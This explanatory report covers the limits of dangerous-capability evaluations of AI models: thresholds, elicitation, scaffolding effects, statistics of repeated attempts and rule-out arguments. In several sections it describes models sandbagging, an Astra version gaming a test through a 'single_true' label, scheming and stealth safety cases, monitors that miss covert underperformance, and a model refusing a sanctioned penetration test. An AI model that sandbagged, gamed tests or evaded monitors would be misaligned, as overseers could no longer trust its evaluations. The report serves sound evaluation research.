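# Limits of dangerous-capability evaluations: gaming, staleness and dependence on scaffolding

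## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and how their results are used

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. Developers mainly test whether a model can break into computer systems, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out AI research with little human help. Such research could produce more capable models faster than people can learn to control them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide what protections a model needs, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

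Dangerous capabilities emerge during training without developers programming them in. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, compared the policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and so require stronger safeguards. Developers compare their test results with these thresholds to judge whether a model has crossed them.

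### Who runs the tests, and in what forms

Developers test their own models, and some also bring in outside testers. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, these included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that measures how well models attack computer systems. Governments also run tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute has examined more than 30 systems since November 2023. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement under which METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, also work inside the company, though their remit there is alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

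The simplest test is a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used two private sets, in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In a more demanding test, the long-form task, a model writes a full laboratory protocol. The institute grades protocols from 1 to 10, and a grade below 5 means that an essential component is missing. It then tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check whether the grades were valid.

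Agent tasks give the model a computer and a goal. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 challenges, the model receives a description of a known software flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into a working attack on a remote machine. To pass, it must retrieve a "flag", a string that the test generates anew for each run, and a second model then checks that the attack used the intended flaw. Larger versions of these tasks, called cyber ranges, simulate a whole network. Because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, testers run each task several times, and the score depends on how they count the attempts. On Irregular's test of long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

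The most expensive tests involve experts or members of the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a test in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Staff supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as controlled trials in which one group gets the model and the other gets only something like web search. In one such study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts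 who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

As a shortcut, a tester can also compare a new model with one that has already been fully evaluated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists this among the common types of assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the tester infers that it poses less biological risk, but this inference is only as reliable as the earlier evaluation.

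### From a threat to a decision

A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation means little until someone connects it to a harm, and Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual steps for doing so. Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with the system and how. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, this triggers an action, such as withholding the model until the developer has dealt with the risk. When the concern is future models, evaluators also look for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous one and so give warning. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough for someone to notice and stop.

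OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle of a threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

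No ethical test can measure either level directly, so OpenAI works backwards from what would stop an attacker. It supposes that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit skill learned at the bench. One proxy for that skill is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, each describing an experiment and offering four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, and the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and uses it as an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

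In the proxy tests for Critical, the model predicts laboratory results, most of them unpublished. In one test, it receives measurements for about half of 411 mutations of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and predicts the rest. SHP2 is harmless, but the skill could carry over to designing something harmful. No human percentile was available for these tests. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the newest ones based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting the thresholds was difficult.

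| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score allowing for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | High | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
| Packaging of viral shells | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | none given |
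| SHP2 protein function | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Critical | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Virus and host evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The last column accounts for refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests and a refusal on a test looks like a lack of knowledge. For the High tests, the company counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on the model's score. For the newer Critical tests, it also runs a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, adjusting for refusals raises the score from below the threshold to above it.

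Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four High tests and on none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology. Under the framework, staff report the scores to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which weighs them with other evidence, such as how sound the tests are. The committee can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or call for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as laboratory studies or expert testing. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the committee's recommendation.

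### Ruling in and ruling out

In the biology result, treating the model as High is a rule-in, because the scores were high enough to act on. Concluding that it is not Critical is a rule-out, which infers from low scores that the model lacks an ability. Rule-outs are less reliable than rule-ins because a low score can also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model could do.

Cybersecurity provides an example of a developer failing to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's threshold for rating a model Critical in this area is met if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule this out for Astra. After gathering more evidence, it concluded in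 *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. The evidence was mixed. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test. But OpenAI's own experts had watched the model break a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel, and failures elsewhere do not negate those successes.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring of its actions and stronger protections against misuse. By then the company was rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, because models were approaching or reaching levels that were hypothetical when OpenAI wrote the policy. The definitions of High and Critical above come from the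 2025 text, which OpenAI still applied to Astra.

### Capability and propensity

These evaluations measure capability, which is what a model is able to do. Propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose, and a model can have much of one and little of the other. In one test, OpenAI plants a honeypot, a storage server that serves as bait, to see whether a model working on a hacking task will attack infrastructure outside the task. Astra showed little propensity to do so. To study how well its monitors caught such attacks, OpenAI had to instruct the model to carry them out, and some of the attacks succeeded. The same setup measured propensity when the testers left the choice to the model and capability when they told it to attack.

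Misuse risk depends on a model's capability, because a criminal will give the instruction. Propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, matters more when the concern is that it will cause harm unprompted. Propensity can also affect test results, because a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to but saw no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

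### What a scaffold is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To attack a network or run an experiment, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes the harness behind Codex, the company's coding agent. A user might ask Codex, for example, to add a diagram to a project's README file.

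1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which files the model may change and whether it may use the network, the current folder, and finally the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. What comes back is a request to run a command that displays the README.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt.
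4. It sends the longer prompt to the model, which can now take the contents into account and request another command, for instance one that writes the diagram into the file.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, such as a note that the diagram is in place, with no request for a tool. That ends the turn.

An agent may go round this loop hundreds of times, and the prompt grows with each step. A model can handle only so much text at once, a limit called the context window, so the Codex scaffold replaces a long history with a shorter stand-in when it gets near the limit. A test usually adds a limit of its own, the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt before the test stops it. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

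Evaluators must choose each of these parts, and a bad choice can make a capable model score poorly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. It also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, so a grader that reads only the final message can misjudge the outcome.

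Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, a better scaffold, further training or more computation. The framework calls for tests that approximate what a determined attacker could extract, using the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test brought out and the best that someone else could bring out of the same model.

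### Three ways the results mislead

Evaluations can fail through gaming, staleness and dependence on scaffolding. Gaming includes sandbagging, which makes a model look weaker than it is, and cheating, which makes it look stronger. OpenAI found a small case of cheating in a test with five candidate proteins, one of which was a true match. The model was not supposed to know how many matches there were, but some unfinished versions of Astra worked it out from a label in the test's software that included the words "single_true". Developers can also game a test, for example by making only a weak attempt to elicit the model's abilities. Staleness occurs when a sound result no longer holds because attackers have better tools than the testers had, or when a test becomes so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. OpenAI retires tests that become too easy in this way. Dependence on scaffolding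 mostly hides ability, because a model that fails with basic tools may succeed with better ones, which anyone misusing it is free to build. Understating a model's abilities is the more dangerous error, since it can lead a developer to release the model without the protections it needs. Overstating them also does harm, through needless restrictions and warnings that people learn to ignore.

The evidence on these failures includes arguments about what a low score can prove. Controlled comparisons run the same model with different scaffolds or amounts of computation and measure how much its score changes. Other experiments test whether evaluators can recover abilities that researchers have deliberately made models hide. Transcripts of real evaluations show cheating, refusals and broken tests. Further evidence comes from comparing test scores with real use, and from the published record of how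 quickly evaluations have gone out of date.

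## The argument: what a low score can and cannot prove

Success on a task without cheating shows that a model has the ability, but failure shows only that this attempt did not bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of it.

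OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". Yet it also relied on low scores to conclude that Astra is not Critical in biology. A lower bound can support that conclusion only if there is also reason to think that no relevant actor could get much more out of the model than the testers did.

Even the lower bound does not necessarily apply to real tasks. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a set will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real tasks do not come from a standard set.

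The likelihood ratio measures the asymmetry. It is the chance of seeing a result if the model has the ability, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model does not. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this ratio to the claim that no method could get a model to produce some harmful output. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced success has a ratio of 100. A failure has a ratio close to 1 no matter how many prompts the testers tried, because when successes are rare, a capable model fails almost as often as an incapable one.

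### What a test must do to bound an actor

In practice, nobody can use every possible method, so the useful question is what a particular actor could get from the model. Call the set of elicitation methods open to that actor A, and the set that the testers tried T. A method here means a whole way of using the model, including the prompts, the scaffold, any further training and the number of attempts. If S(m) is the score that the model reaches with method m, then:

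- the most the actor can get is the maximum of S(m) over all methods in A
- the most the test can show is the maximum of S(m) over all methods in T

A test result is an upper limit on what an actor could achieve with the model if the testers' best method scores at least as high as the best method open to the actor. Testers cannot check this directly because they have not tried every method the actor could use. They can argue for it by showing that for each of those methods, they tried one at least as strong, even if it was a different one. For example, testers with a helpful-only model do not need the tricks that an outsider would use to get around refusals.

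The argument assumes that a method produces the same score in a test as in real use. This assumption fails if the model sandbags, because S(m) is then lower in the test. So the bound holds only if the testers' methods were at least as strong as the actor's and the model did not sandbag.

Suppose a model would score 10% with basic tools, 40% with a good scaffold and 60% after fine-tuning. Testers who try the basic tools and the good scaffold report 40%. That is an upper limit on what an outsider could get from the model with scaffolds no better than the testers'. A thief who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can fine-tune it could reach 60%. If the model also recognises the test and halves its score on purpose, the testers report 20%, which is too low to be an upper limit even for the outsider.

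### Bounding people and bounding models

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses a demanding definition of capability evaluation, under which the evaluation must produce a number that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The paper then distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts a limit on what a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts a limit on what the model itself might do when inputs in deployment unlock behaviour that the test did not.

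Both replace the person or model of concern with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For a human attacker, the stand-in is a red team, a group that the developer employs to attack its own system. Testers judge whether the red team is strong enough mostly by comparing its labour and skills with those of the likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try an attack and be more skilled.

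No red team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early argument for testing models for dangerous abilities, raised the related problem that a model might later use other, newer models as tools. It called such tests necessary but not sufficient. Redwood proposes bounding the risk for a fixed set of conditions and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

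Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder. The model might sandbag (deliberately underperform), keep an aversion to harmful tasks even in its helpful-only version, or imitate how a person would do the task when a less human strategy would work better. Redwood argues that helpful-only training should remove a habit that shows up across many tasks, such as a general aversion to harm, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks. But sandbagging could be confined to the few tasks that matter most, so this training might not affect it. One possible remedy is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, which researchers have tried on models made to hide their abilities.

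A developer can also look for signs of sandbagging in the scores, such as a model falling well below the trend of its predecessors or failing easy questions while answering hard ones. But these signs are weak when nobody knows what score to expect. Monitoring the model's written reasoning can also miss sandbagging. After telling Astra to underperform and to hide it, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. This test does not show that Astra sandbagged in the biology or cybersecurity evaluations.

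### The assumptions behind a rule-out

A developer can elicit a model's capabilities well and still draw the wrong conclusion from a low score. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions that must hold before an existing model's failure on a test can show that it is safe. They think evaluators might be able to justify all three for misuse by people, but are far less hopeful about a model acting on its own.

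| Assumption | What has to be true | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete threat modelling | Evaluators have considered every route to harm that the actor could find | Possible, but hard for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| Valid proxy tasks | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Possible, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way, since a model may succeed by inhuman means |
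| Adequate elicitation | Evaluators get at least as much from the model as the actor could | Possible, if evaluators have access that attackers lack | No clear way, since evaluators must get close to the model's true limit |

A low score on a proxy task can rule out a dangerous act only if success on the proxy is necessary for that act. For instance, a test of laboratory troubleshooting can rule out help with a weapon only if nobody could make the weapon with help from a model that fails the test.

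Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how this can go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini did not have the abilities it would need.

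Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they dispute the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents. They show that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that does enormous damage, though not that a hostile model could get a harmful change accepted. If a model could cause harm this way, a low stealth score would not rule it out.

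The reviewers also could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds DeepMind's argument into a larger safety case, lists this as an open objection of high importance, because scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might make the system better at stealth than the tested model was. The larger case relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards, so it is weakened less by many objections that would defeat an argument based on inability alone.

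Ruling out danger in a model that does not yet exist takes more assumptions. Evaluators need all three of those in the table, applied to future threats and to precursor abilities. Barnett and Thiergart add four more:

- The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability.
- The gap between them, measured in training computation, must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
- Evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computation.
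- Their forecasts must be accurate.

Of these four, Barnett and Thiergart think only the tracking looks feasible, and it would depend on honest reports from developers. Some abilities arrive in a predictable order. For example, a model learns basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But a precursor and a dangerous ability could also appear at the same time if both depend on some third factor, in which case the precursor would give no warning.

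### A worked example: repeated attempts

The number of attempts is part of an elicitation method, and we can calculate how far it can make a test misleading. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the standard formula used in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025).

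If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, a tester who runs the task ten times has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing no successes. An attacker who can make 200 attempts has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of succeeding at least once.

The tester does not know that the true rate is 2% and has to infer it from the ten failures. The usual approach is to find the highest success rate at which ten failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives about 26%, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below that. For larger tests, the limit after n failures in a row is about 3/n.

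More failures give a tighter bound, but the attacker's chance falls slowly:

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success per attempt | Attacker's chance in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.8% |

A tester who makes as many attempts as the attacker and fails every time still cannot rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. To rule out a chance above 5%, the tester needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make, or nearly 11,700 if the attacker can make 200. The calculation matters most when failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker, as when someone tries an exploit on a private copy of the software. Against a live network, an early failure may alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get 200 attempts.

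### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this leaves out methods that use information from earlier attempts, such as repairing code in response to error messages. An attacker who uses such methods can do better than the formula predicts.

Failures can also share a cause. If a missing tool defeats every attempt, the tester learns little more from ten failures than from one. An attacker with the same setup would fail 200 times too, but one who adds the tool might succeed at once. Related prompts create a similar problem, for which Kaur describes the standard correction. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last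 answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

An average over many tasks can mislead as well. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 50 tasks averages 2%, and so does a model that always solves one task and never solves the other 49. Given 200 attempts per task, the first model would be expected to solve about 49 tasks, while the second would still solve one.

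Real results lie between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated attempts by small models at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attacks on larger models with 159 harmful prompts. On each individual task, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the tasks, it usually fell much more slowly, because attempts at a few very hard tasks kept failing.

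Testers can use this pattern to forecast the results of more attempts. Kazdan and colleagues estimate how difficulty varies across tasks and then calculate the success rate for a larger number of attempts. Their forecasts matched the results of 10,000 attempts per problem more closely than those of earlier methods did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare harmful outputs across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts help testers anticipate an attacker who repeats the same method more times, but not one who finds a better method.

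### Is an upper bound possible at all?

Barnett and Thiergart hold that more thorough testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities as long as evaluators judge ability from behaviour. Someone may always find a better scaffold, a better training method or a new way of interacting with the model. A model that has only part of a dangerous skill might also learn the rest from material it reads while working. Because the possible methods are endless, no finite test can cover them all.

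The reply is that real actors have limited skill, time and money. For example, the threshold for weapons of mass destruction in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, concerned people with a basic scientific education, according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Testers can try to outdo such an attacker by using more staff, expert advisers and a helpful-only model that they can fine-tune.

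Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply for misuse in principle, though in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time fell short. The testers' advantage depends on keeping the weights secure, because an attacker who has them can fine-tune the model too. A state might match the testers' resources, and its true abilities are secret. It may have little use for a model that is weaker than its own experts, unless the model offers new abilities or cheap automation. The reply also does not cover a model acting on its own, because limits on human skill do not limit how well the model can use its abilities.

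Where the reply applies, a failed red-team campaign can be strong evidence that a model's risk is acceptable. Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed against 90% of models that pose an elevated risk and 10% of those whose risk is acceptable. If the two kinds of model seemed equally likely beforehand, one failed campaign cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 10%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of the acceptable models, a failure cuts that chance only to 40%.

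To know that a campaign has a 90% success rate, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their methods work on them. Even with a positive control, a model that recognises the test could make the method look stronger than it is. The evidence needed also depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the test results must be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Three independent failures of the campaign with a 90% success rate would be enough.

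The objection therefore refutes the claim that a model lacks an ability under every possible method, but not a narrower claim, such as that a novice with a year and no access to the weights could not use the model to build a weapon. Whether a test supports even the narrower claim depends on how much a better method would raise the score. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic staff member conceded that the company's tests had involved "significant under-elicitation", but said that the model was far enough from the thresholds for the risk to be low. That defence is sound if better elicitation adds a few percentage points but not if it multiplies the score by ten, and argument alone cannot settle which it would do.

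## Controlled comparisons: the same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can run one model on the same tasks in different scaffolds to measure how much a better method would add to its score. In published comparisons, the smallest effect is almost nothing and the largest is a rise from 5% to 100%. The size of the effect depends on the task, the model, and whatever else changed along with the scaffold.

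### Early measurements

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that improve a model after its main training and sorts them into five groups: giving the model tools, writing better prompts, building scaffolds, choosing among several candidate answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Because each technique raises scores on different tests, the paper converts the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

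For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. With LATS, an agent scaffold that tries several lines of action and learns from the ones that fail, GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 at programming. That gain was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training computation, but LATS took about 80 times as much computation to run. Most of the techniques in the survey gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and any fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

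The individual estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often calculate only a lower bound. A large gain on one test also does not mean the model improved as much overall. For many scaffolds, they could give no figure. A language model with no scaffold cannot run a chemistry experiment, for instance, so there is no baseline score to compare against.

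Six months later, a rerun of one company's tests showed how misleading the results of a weak set-up could be. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) is a suite of security tests for language models, some of which measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in short programs. The models did poorly on these, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. But each model had to read a whole program and answer at once, without reasoning in writing or running the program.

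Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two categories of these tests in a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and automatic checking of its answers, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also repeated Meta's original set-up with more attempts, which separates the effect of retrying from that of the other changes. The table gives their scores in one category, where 1.00 means the model passed every test.

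| Model | Meta's set-up, 1 attempt | Meta's set-up, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 1.00 from the 0.05 that Meta had reported. Retrying alone explains little of the gain, since 20 attempts in Meta's set-up reached only 0.20. The gain was smaller in the other, harder category. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in 20 attempts with Naptime, compared with 0.32 without it.

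The rerun refuted Meta's inference from the low scores, but it did not show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand stressed that the tests were small, isolated puzzles, each with a flaw that was reached through the program's input. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to security researchers' daily work.

Two testers can also get very different results from the same model when neither set out to compare scaffolds. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had earlier got 0.51 from that model on the same tasks. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the two models. The scaffold may not account for the whole gap between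 testers, since their evaluations could also have differed in the number of attempts or the time allowed.

### How large the effect is in newer models

The most systematic comparison is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which preregistered its hypotheses and ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions. GAIA is a public set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps, and it covers ordinary tasks rather than dangerous ones. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plans, carries out the plan with tools, and judges whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, it writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

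The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software fault ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

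The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus 4.7, but it shrinks to 14 if runs that ended in the fault count as failures. The fault arose when Claude models fetched web pages, and questions that need many web pages may not be typical, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate.

The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two and no text editor, so any comparison with it mixes the effects of structure and tools. The planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores on them differed by less than two points. Most of the 28 points could therefore come from the tools. But the gap between those two scaffolds was 11 points for Gemini and 26 for Haiku, so structure alone can matter a great deal for some models. Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, and a scaffold that forces a model to plan might add less when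 the model already reasons at length.

Scaffolds also made a large difference in a test much closer to a real attack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten paid professionals look for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The university had agreed to the test, and staff watched the agents throughout. Each valid flaw earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

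One study compared GPT-5 in five scaffolds with ten professionals. In ARTEMIS, which was built for the study, GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat five of the professionals. In Codex, it scored 38.6 and beat two. In CyAgent, an older research scaffold, it scored 19.4 and came below all ten. It found nothing in the other two scaffolds because it refused the task in one and stalled early in the other.

A second version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and took second place overall, but it used a mixture of models, so its score does not isolate the effect of the scaffold. The GPT-5 results are also limited, because Lin and colleagues had too few runs for statistical tests, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But a tester who had used only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was weaker than every professional in the study.

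In the same comparison on Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They had expected little difference because ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge. It helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, whereas each Cybench puzzle involves a single machine. A tester who checks a scaffold only on short tasks can therefore miss what it adds on long ones.

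Improving an agent need not cost much. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with less than $36 of computing (eight hours on one high-end AI chip) and no help from human experts or stronger models. They started with an open model of 32 billion parameters that, with a single attempt at each, solved 58% of 36 test puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The attacker could retry, allow more steps, have the model revise its own prompt after each failure, fine-tune it on its own successes, or have it redesign its own scaffold. The best of these methods raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

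Much of that gain came from retrying with revised prompts, so it was not due to the scaffold alone. Redesigning the scaffold did raise the success rate on a single attempt, but the search for a better design was noisy and took more computation. The puzzles were also easy compared with real attacks. Still, the result undermines any safety argument that assumes an attacker will use a model as released.

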